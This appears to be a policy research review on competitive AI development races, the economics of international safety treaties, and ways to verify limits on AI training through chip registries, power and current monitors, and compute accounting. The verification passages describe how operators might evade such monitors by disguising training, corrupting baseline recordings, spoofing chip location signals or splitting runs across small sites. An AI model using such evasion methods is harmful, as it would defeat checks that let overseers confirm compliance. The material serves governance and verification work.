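Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it usually helps. The results differ because Armstrong's teams make a single choice, so they can use information only to judge how much risk they must take to win. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to a rival's move, so each has a reason to hold back while the other does. Jensen and colleagues cite an intermediate result from Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who found that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is very hostile and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

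### What a month of delay is worth

Gan quantifies how much faster companies go when they race. Gan assumes that each company devotes a fixed share of its computing to safety and chooses how to divide the rest between research and customers. A company that does less research takes longer to reach the end of the dangerous period, but safety researchers have learned more by the time it gets there.

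The value of a month, *V*, is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, *H*. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where e is about 2.718, so a 75 per cent chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.39. If a month is worth 8.3 per cent, waiting one month lowers *H* by 0.083 and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent.

If one of *N* companies slows down by a month, it gets only part of this benefit, *V*/*N*, because the others are still producing their share of the hazard. It also gives up two things. One is *r*, the loss from receiving its money a month later. The other is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, the loss from a lower chance of winning the market, where *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The company therefore slows down only if

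*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Gan uses three companies, an *r* of 0.25 per cent a month, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of one half. The right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent. Under a common rule, the companies count the whole hazard, and delay doesn't affect who wins because all of them wait. They accept another month of delay whenever *V* is at least *r*, which is 0.25 per cent. A racing company therefore requires 33 times as much safety to accept each month of delay.

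| Situation | Computing used for research | Length of dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
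| Three race, head start half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |

The 4.1 per cent given earlier for a common rule also assumes every company raises its safety share to 25 per cent. Research at 0.06 per cent of computing is close to a complete pause. This near-pause ends after 69 months only because Gan assumes computing power keeps doubling every six months.

One company achieves much less by slowing down alone than a common rule would. If it cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals go from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This fall is 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. The rivals slow down only because of the size of the prize Gan chose, and with a smaller prize they could speed up. In the model, the White House Accord doesn't slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its own speed.

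Better safety methods also reduce the danger less when nothing restrains companies' speed, because companies respond to the lower danger by racing harder. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at the companies' present speed, but it falls only to 66 per cent because they race harder.

Gan finds one way to slow the companies without a rule. If every company immediately published all its discoveries about AI capabilities, none could get ahead. Each company's research would also speed up all the others, so it would have to take into account all the hazard it added. The companies would then slow to the pace that the common rule would set. In practice, companies would delay publication or keep some work private, and rivals abroad could use whatever the companies published.

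These results depend on scenario inputs, not estimates. Gan assumed that racing companies use half of their computing for research, then chose *κ* to produce that result. The 8.3 per cent is therefore how much companies must gain from haste if they race that fast and the danger is as high as assumed, not evidence that they race. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the required gain falls to 1.7 per cent a month, and a common rule reduces the danger to about 4 per cent.

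Gan's model also concerns speed rather than running cost. Customer revenue doesn't affect the companies' choices, and every company spends the same share on safety. The model therefore can't predict whether a company with a more expensive safe product would lose its customers to a cheaper rival.

### An experiment with human players

Modellers assume players consistently pursue their own interests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how people played such a race. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each took the role of a company and played against one other person for at least five rounds. After that, each further round had a one in five chance of ending the game.

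A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half and paid more in every round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, far more than anyone could normally earn along the way. But a winner who had played unsafe could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who played unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

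The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. People played unsafe just as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. Nor could the researchers predict someone's choices from how much risk that person accepted in a separate gambling task. People in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, took somewhat more risks than the others. (One caption in the paper states the opposite, but the regressions and effect sizes point this way.)

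The rival's previous choice mattered more. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had played unsafe in the previous round. This fits the idea of a race to the bottom, in which each side lowers its precautions because the other has.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out how each player had started. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimate was reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to play unsafe again. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

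The experiment can't show that competition causes carelessness, because every player had a competitor. The players also risked only their own winnings. An executive who cuts safety work may endanger millions of people. That could make the executive more careful than a player, or less careful if other people bear most of the harm.

### Whether the models fit the AI industry

Sceptics can object that these models fit drug companies, which don't generally compete by cutting safety, as well as they fit the meatpackers that did. Whether competition leads to a race to the bottom varies by industry, so it has to be determined from evidence about each one.

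The models are compatible with this objection because their results depend on what precautions cost and who bears the harm. Jensen and colleagues allow *θ* to be negative, meaning that better performance makes safety easier. They think this could happen in markets where only safe products perform well, such as self-driving cars. In Tsoy's travel agency example, competition likewise leads the agencies to spend more on safety, because a faulty chatbot costs them money.

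AI companies probably face pressure both to improve safety and to cut it, because customers notice when a model deletes files but can't tell whether its developer spent enough time checking it for hidden aims. Competition could therefore make AI more dependable in everyday use while reducing the work that protects against catastrophe. A good safety record on ordinary tasks would then be poor evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

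Companies' behavior under pressure is also harder to interpret than the models suggest. When Anthropic rushed out Claude Fable 5 with a crude biology filter, it gave up usefulness rather than protection, the opposite of what we would expect in a simple race to the bottom. Executives' statements are weak evidence too, because blaming rivals for the pace gives a company an excuse to keep up.

### What would settle the question

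Researchers could start with an experiment that varies the competition instead of the risk. Some participants would race a rival, and others would face the same choices and rewards alone, with a fixed target to beat. If both groups took equal risks, the cause would be the reward for speed and not the presence of a rival. Another group could play a game in which an unsafe winner also harms bystanders. The paper on the human experiment suggests testing monitoring, commitments, liability and coordinated slowdowns in the same way. Researchers would need to register the prediction about falling behind before collecting data.

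Records from inside the companies would be better evidence. Outside evaluators could log when each safety test began, how much time the company had planned for it and whether it finished before release. They could then check whether companies shortened or dropped tests in the weeks after a rival launched a strong model. Comparing release times alone would be misleading, because companies can also save time harmlessly, as OpenAI did by reusing data and code. The evaluators would have to compare the same tests at the same standard.

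Economists could also measure how much a head start is worth. In Gan's scenario, each month ahead improves a company's odds against a rival by about 8 per cent, and halving that effect slows the race from 18 to 29 months. Data on how many customers a company gains by releasing first, and how many it keeps after rivals catch up, would help show whether 8 per cent is realistic. If customers switch back within weeks, companies have less to lose by waiting than the model assumes. The prize for reaching far more powerful AI first would be the hardest part to measure, because nobody has won it yet and companies may be racing for what they imagine it to be.

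## Whether states will pay for a costlier safe option

A country that imposes costly safety rules on its companies lowers the risk of catastrophe for every other country too, but no higher authority can make the others contribute. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer keeping it to breaking it.

Most of the research on such agreements comes from environmental policy, where states have repeatedly had to choose between a cheap harmful product and a more expensive safe one.

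### How many countries join a treaty

Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) models how many countries will keep an agreement that nobody can enforce. In the simplest version of the model, each country either acts or does nothing. Acting costs the country *c* and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of *b*. If *c* is greater than *b*, no country gains by acting alone, and the number that will join a treaty is the smallest whole number above *c*/*b*.

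Suppose there are ten countries, *b* is 1 and *c* is 2.5. Three countries join, and each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one of them left, the other two would each lose 0.5 by carrying on, so they would stop too. The country that left would then get nothing, so it stays. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it gets 3 by staying out and only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining. The total gain across all ten countries is 22.5, compared with 75 if all ten joined.

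The ten countries could instead agree that everyone will act and that everyone will stop forever if anyone leaves. This threat would work if countries believed it. But once one country had left, the other nine would each get 6.5 by continuing and nothing by stopping, so they would meet and decide to continue. Barrett excludes this threat because he counts only punishments that countries would still want to carry out after talking it over.

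The result depends on the cost of acting in a surprising way.

| Cost of acting | Countries that act | Total gain | Total gain if all ten acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, without a treaty | 95 | 95 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All ten countries join a treaty only when they have little to gain from it. Cutting the cost from 2.5 to 1.5 even makes the world worse off, because the treaty is then worth keeping with only two members, so the third drops out. Making safety somewhat cheaper may therefore not help much between states. The cost has to fall below what a country gains from its own precautions, and then no treaty is necessary.

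Later work is a little more hopeful. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) finds that at most three countries join in the standard model with rising costs, but that more may join if the members can choose how long the agreement lasts. When some countries stay out, the members may sign only a short agreement and hope for more members next time. Short agreements discourage investment in clean technology, which also hurts the countries that stayed out, so staying out becomes less attractive. The economists Karp and Simon measure the smallest reduction in costs that would support a coalition of a given size.

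Barrett argues that a treaty that deters countries from leaving will also deter them from cheating, since leaving is the most harmful thing a member can do. Harstad thinks cheating can be the harder problem, because a country that cheats benefits from the others' restraint until they notice. Harstad's worry seems more relevant to AI, where a secret project might finish before anyone noticed it.

### When one defector can cause the whole harm

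In the example, each extra country that acts makes everyone a little safer. Cutting carbon emissions works like this, but preventing an uncontrolled superintelligence may instead be what economists call a weakest-link problem, because restraint by nine states achieves little if a tenth builds one.

Suppose each of the ten countries gets 10 if all of them act and nothing if any of them fails to. A country that expects the other nine to act now gets 7.5 by acting and nothing otherwise, so an agreement that all ten act is self-enforcing and yields the full 75. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which acting is worthwhile only if a country is more than 25 per cent confident that all nine others will act. If the nine decide independently, each must be about 86 per cent likely to act.

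Eradicating smallpox was a problem of this kind. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* notes that the last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and that the disease would have survived if health workers had failed to contain it there. Rich countries also gained from eradication, because they could stop using a costly and sometimes dangerous vaccine. Countries that lacked the means to eliminate the disease needed help. The benefits were more than 400 times the cost, but the campaign struggled to raise money and nearly failed.

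*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could similarly lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But no government expected to gain by keeping smallpox, whereas a state that thinks it can control superintelligence may hope to gain by building it while others hold back. If such a state expects 12 from defecting, it will not settle for 7.5. The other nine together gain 67.5 from its restraint, so they could pay it the 4.5 difference. But every other state would then have a reason to claim that it was tempted to defect too.

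Some AI safety work needs no agreement. Resources contrasts smallpox with an asteroid on course for Earth, which a single country would have good reason to deflect at its own expense. Inventing a reliable method of controlling advanced AI would be similar to deflecting the asteroid, but getting every developer to use the method might require agreement.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, because they destroy the ozone layer. Almost every country has joined, and it's the usual example of states choosing a safer product over a cheaper one.

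The Montreal Protocol's benefits far exceeded its costs for the countries that led it. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of roughly $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had made the cuts alone, the estimated benefit was about $1.4 trillion, which puts the model's *c*/*b* below 0.02. Barrett concludes that every industrial country would have wanted to ban CFCs even if no other country did.

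Substitutes for CFCs also arrived quickly once companies expected a market for them. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop them in about five years if regulation gave it a reason to, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Governments first agreed only to halve CFC use. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved that date up to 1996.

The harder task was to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty, so the protocol banned trade in CFCs between members and non-members. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that trade bans often lack credibility because they hurt the countries that impose them. This one was credible because members did not want to lose their industry to non-members.

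Lecture slides on Barrett's later work, Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), show how such a ban creates a tipping point. In the original ten-country example, suppose members and non-members stop trading, and each lost trading partner lowers a country's payoff by 0.6. If five countries have joined, a sixth does better by staying out (2.0) than by joining (1.1). If six have joined, a seventh does better by joining (2.7) than by staying out (2.4), and the remaining countries follow. If each lost partner lowers the payoff by less than about 0.17, no number of members is enough to make joining worthwhile.

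Poorer countries had less to gain from the treaty and could not easily afford substitutes. In 1990 richer members set up a fund to cover the extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which they soon did. Barrett thinks the payments also made it fair to threaten these countries with a trade ban. When Russia said it might not comply, the other members persuaded it to do so by hinting that they would restrict its trade.

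The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that states can use trade restrictions and payments to spread a cheap precaution worldwide, but much weaker evidence that they can spread one the leading countries would not have taken anyway.

### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, by 2008–2012. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that this safer option would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it benefits of only $12 billion. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and China joined without having to cut anything.

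Countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol had little reason to comply. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent, but it could bargain for an easy target in that period or leave. Resources reports that by the end of 2007 Canada's emissions were more than 30 per cent above its limit. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011.

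Barrett had warned in 1999 that this might happen. He criticised the negotiators for working out detailed targets before asking what kind of agreement they could enforce. His advice to start with enforcement applies equally to limits on AI training, where most proposals begin with a number. But Kyoto would still have been expensive if the negotiators had followed that advice, and a stronger penalty might have persuaded more countries to stay out.

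### Oil tankers

Shipping shows how a costly standard can spread without a world government. In 1954 governments agreed to restrict the oil that tankers could discharge when cleaning their tanks at sea. Crews often ignored the rules because nobody could monitor them on the open ocean.

Treaties in 1973 and 1978 instead required large new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks. The tanks made ships more expensive, but any port inspector could see whether a ship had them, and a port could detain it or turn it away if it didn't. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found that nearly all the tankers covered by the rule complied.

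Suppose a ship would earn 100 over its life, spread evenly across the world's ports, and the extra tanks cost 5. If ports that together handle more than 5 per cent of the ship's business refuse to admit it without the tanks, the owner loses more by leaving them out than by installing them. A few big importing countries can therefore set the standard for almost everyone.

An AI company that sells abroad is in much the same position as a tanker owner. But a government can use its own AI system for research or war without selling it, while a tanker is useless if it can't enter a port.

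### Climate clubs

After Kyoto, Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that countries with a common minimum carbon price form a "climate club" and put a small tariff on all imports from non-members. *Earth stewardship* compares this with Montreal's threat to restrict trade. In Nordhaus's simulation of 15 regions, a tariff of about 2 per cent brought almost all of them into the club when the carbon price was $25 a ton, but at $100 a ton even a 10 per cent tariff left it well short of full membership.

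A club can therefore sustain a moderate premium for the safer option, but the penalty for staying out has to grow with that premium. The simulation also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. If they do, the members may decide that the tariff costs them more than it is worth.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show that linking trade to cooperation on a shared problem creates, at best, a coordination game. Countries will join if they expect enough others to join, but they may all stay out. A club of democracies around the supply of AI chips, like the one Amodei proposed, would face the same difficulty at the start, but it would have an advantage because its first members would include the countries that control most of the supply.

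### Known and unknown thresholds

A clear danger line can reduce the need for enforcement. If every country knows that going any further will bring disaster, each has its own reason to stop. In such a case, Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement".

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in an experiment published in 2012. Players in groups of ten had 20 tokens each and could give them to a common fund. A player's first ten tokens cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Each player received 5 cents for every token in the fund. If the fund ended below 150 tokens, every player lost €15.

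Most groups that knew the threshold in advance reached it. In other groups, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 tokens, and the players learned where it was only after they had contributed. These groups gave far too little. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that across several such experiments, cooperation collapses when the threshold is uncertain, and catastrophe is almost guaranteed.

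This happens because the value of one more token to the giver depends on whether the threshold is known. When the threshold is 150 and the fund stands at 149, one more token costs the giver at most €1 and saves them €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra token lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the giver, and the token also pays them 5 cents, for a total of 20 cents, much less than the €1 it can cost. The same token is worth €2 to the group, so the players face a prisoner's dilemma again.

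With these stakes, cooperation should break down once the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 16 tokens. An extra token is worth €1.55 to the giver if the range is 145 to 155, but only 80 cents if it is 140 to 160. Barrett and Dannenberg tested groups on both sides of such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around it.

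*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* found that players still cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. Groups in similar games did better when players offered early to contribute and shared the burden fairly. They had particular trouble when they didn't know the odds, which is the situation governments face with AI.

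### What a pause would cost two rivals

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks whether two countries would pay for a joint pause in frontier AI. One of them is six months behind. If the leader pauses alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. If *u* is the follower's progress from such ideas divided by its progress from its own research, and both kinds of progress follow constant rates, the catch-up time is

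(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

times the lead. When *u* is 4, this is about 2.

Restraint by one country can still backfire. In the model, a national limit on monthly risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent if nobody else is racing. But if the follower keeps racing, the limit raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. The limit slows the leader mainly near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up and both countries have dangerous systems.

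A joint pause avoids this, and Gan assumes that each country values it at 2.5, compared with 1.0 for a race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival never responds, while the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes development and both get 1.0. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is therefore enough to deter cheating, because

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

The countries must pay for the monitoring, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. Monitoring also becomes more expensive over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A secret project started later would catch up sooner, so inspectors would have less time to find it.

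| Month of the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country | Gain left over from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last 31.8 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never start. At the original monitoring cost, a verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research extends the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months, because it makes the pause more valuable.

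Closely matched rivals have the most trouble reaching an agreement. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible unless monitoring gets cheaper. This partly supports Anthropic's view that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. But a follower that expects to lose a race has less to gain from a pause that preserves the leader's advantage. When the leader's share of control after a race rises from 50 to 55 per cent, the agreement lasts only 10.8 months.

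Greater danger does not always make an agreement easier. Gan also tries the risks from the original scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a country that discovered a rival's secret project would rather let the rival win than rejoin the race, so the threat to rejoin does not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made the race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 monitoring costs too much. When the danger at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

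All these payoffs are assumptions, so the dates are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing that two governments could each want a pause and still refuse to pay for the checks it needs.

### How AI compares with the earlier cases

Cooperation is easier while few countries are at the frontier. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation, but even three may be too many. The United States and China are well ahead of everyone else, so an agreement between them could cover most of the danger for a few years. As training gets cheaper, more countries will be able to reach the same level, and the problem will start to resemble the one the Kyoto Protocol faced.

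The concentrated supply of AI chips also makes it easier to penalise countries that stay out of an agreement. Advanced chips, like CFCs, come from a small number of producers, whereas greenhouse gases come from almost every economic activity, which makes it hard to penalise a country that refuses to limit them. Members would have their own reason to withhold chips from outsiders, who could otherwise use them to overtake the members. China would be harder to exclude because it has its own chipmakers.

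AI's military value makes an agreement harder. Secretly making CFCs would have saved a country some money on refrigerators but given it no power over its neighbours. A secret lead in AI could give it such power, though how much the lead is worth depends on what the country could do with it. In Gan's main case, the follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still builds the most advanced system first once it resumes. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because it lets the follower disable its rival's defences.

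The most serious obstacle may be that nobody knows which AI system would be the first that people can't control, whereas scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer. A treaty can set a definite limit on training, as MIRI's draft does, but a state that slightly exceeds it has no reason to expect disaster, so the parties have to enforce the limit themselves.

States will probably accept precautions as cheap as today's misuse filters, since a country's own benefit could easily exceed the cost. The earlier cases give much less reason to expect them to accept years of delay, unless they come to believe that going ahead without it is likely to destroy them too.

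### What would settle the question

The American study of CFCs showed that the cuts were worth making even if no other country made them. Economists could attempt the same calculation for AI, separately for the United States and China. They would estimate how much a precaution or a delay would cost each country, and how much it would reduce that country's risk if its rival did nothing. Estimates of the risk would vary enormously, but the calculation would show at what levels of risk each government should act alone, join an agreement or refuse.

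Governments' decisions would be stronger evidence than economists' calculations. The two countries could start with a shared precaution that adds about 1 per cent to computing costs, then consider one that adds 10 per cent, and later a pause of a month. The step at which one of them refused would show roughly how much it was willing to give up for safety. A country might also refuse because it feared the other would cheat, so they would need to negotiate checks on compliance separately from the precaution itself.

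Researchers could also adapt the threshold experiments by using two or three players instead of ten and letting a player who contributed less gain power over the others as well as save money. If players who knew the threshold still cooperated, better tests for dangerous capabilities could make an agreement much more likely. If they stopped cooperating, governments would have to reduce the military advantage of cheating before they could expect one another to pay for safety.

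## Whether restraint can be verified

A state that suspects its rival of cheating has little reason to keep an agreement, so each side needs a way to verify that the other is complying. In the long-delay race, a state no longer gains by cheating once the chance of timely discovery reaches 37.5 per cent. Inspectors with unrestricted access might well achieve that, but states rarely grant such access because inspectors would also see much else that states want to hide.

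### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, trace many failed negotiations to a conflict between transparency and security. Inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states keep arming even though both would gain by stopping.

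The long-delay race shows how the second requirement can fail. Two evenly matched countries each get 6.0 if they keep their agreement and 4.0 if they abandon it and race. But if inspections taught one country enough about the other's methods to raise its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, it would get 6.4 by racing and would do better to break the agreement. The agreement survives only if inspections leave that chance at 75 per cent or less.

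Restraint is harder to verify when inspectors need to enter buildings that hold other secrets. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the inspections could have shown his enemies how to reach him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

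AI data centres pose a similar problem. The chips inspectors would want to check also hold model weights, training methods and perhaps military work. An inspector who copied the weights could wipe out the inspected country's lead.

### The Cold War record

Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic work and inspected it freely, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs only once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and regarded the inspections as a cover for espionage. It was also secretly building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, so better inspection rules might not have saved the plan.

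The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 avoided the dispute by leaving inspections out. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, partly hidden within a civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A later attempt to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft rules, arguing that they would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching violators.

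The United States and the Soviet Union did accept inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of their land-based missiles. Satellites couldn't count these missiles reliably because they travelled on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept them either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

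In the second round, American negotiators asked for close inspection of a single missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Americans knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the checks were good enough. Coe and Vaynman write that Soviet political leaders had concluded that their military opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

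Such access lasts only as long as both sides allow it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the parties later abandoned the INF Treaty, and that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, another nuclear treaty.

States have found it easier to limit weapons they can count from outside. Between the world wars they limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards where spies could see them. They reached no agreement on military aircraft, partly because a civilian aircraft factory could switch to making bombers. AI resembles battleships in that a large data centre is hard to hide, but it resembles aircraft in that the same chips can train a dangerous model or help doctors read scans. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that states want to curb the military uses of such a technology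 without losing the civilian ones.

### Counting and locating chips

Chips are probably the easiest part of AI to check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a registry that follows each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They think the registry could work because so few companies are involved in making the chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the special memory these chips need, and one makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of sites.

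A registry of new chips does not locate old ones. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

If states let them in, inspectors could start counting chips in known data centres immediately and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also considers locating chips remotely by having them answer signals from servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Inspectors could then check a chip's location without visiting.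 But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer in its place, so chips would first need better protection against tampering.

Smaller hidden data centres are harder to find. The table's standard chip is Nvidia's H100, with an assumed speed of half its maximum.

| Chips | Power | What an observer might see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
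|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 63 years |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as 100 chips.

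Whether a violation can be detected therefore depends heavily on where the limit is set. Reaching 10²⁶ operations within a year would take more than 6,000 chips, which is close to the size that satellites can detect. But someone with 100 chips in a container could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty within eight months, with no visible sign from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state trying hard to hide its sites could conceal ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

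### Checking for large training runs

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must find out what the chips are doing. In "compute accounting", a data centre keeps a log of its work. Inspectors re-run a sample of it on computers that both sides trust, then work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a banned run. Suppose they can account for 95 per cent of the chip time at a site with 10,000 chips. The other 5 per cent would be enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in under two months, but reaching 10²⁶ would take almost 13 years.

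Electrical measurements could reveal work that the log leaves out. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current in a single Nvidia chip and could tell training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of banned work. It records the current while a chip does its permitted tasks, then raises an alarm whenever the current differs from that recording. It caught all 188 complete episodes of hidden training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But an operator who corrupts the original recording can make the monitor ineffective without triggering an alarm. Kimpson tested only one chip and a very small model, so the result may not carry over to a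 data centre.

A meter on the whole building would be easier to install and to protect from tampering. Training makes the building's power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute observations.

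The best disguise tested escaped detection in up to 73 per cent of those observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also took 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model, or roughly two to four times the normal amount, so cheating raises the cost of training too. The false-alarm rate for a day of readings was 0.1 per cent, so 1,000 monitored sites would give inspectors about one false alarm a day to follow up. Nobody has yet shown that these results hold in a real data centre, and some other repetitive work also sets off the meter.

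A cheat might instead spread a training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can pass between groups of, say, 128 chips, which would slow training far more than answering customers. A model with a trillion parameters might have to exchange 2 terabytes at each training step, while an answer to a customer is a few kilobytes. At 4 megabytes a second, the training step would take almost six days and the answer about a thousandth of a second. The limit would be less effective against training methods that need less communication, and against reinforcement learning, much of which consists of generating answers.

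Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining technical evidence from electrical sensors, security features in the chips and taps on the cables between them with evidence from whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. If three of these methods each had an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing a cheat, together they would have a 49 per cent chance, enough to deter cheating in the long-delay race. One careful deception might defeat several methods at once, which would lower that figure.

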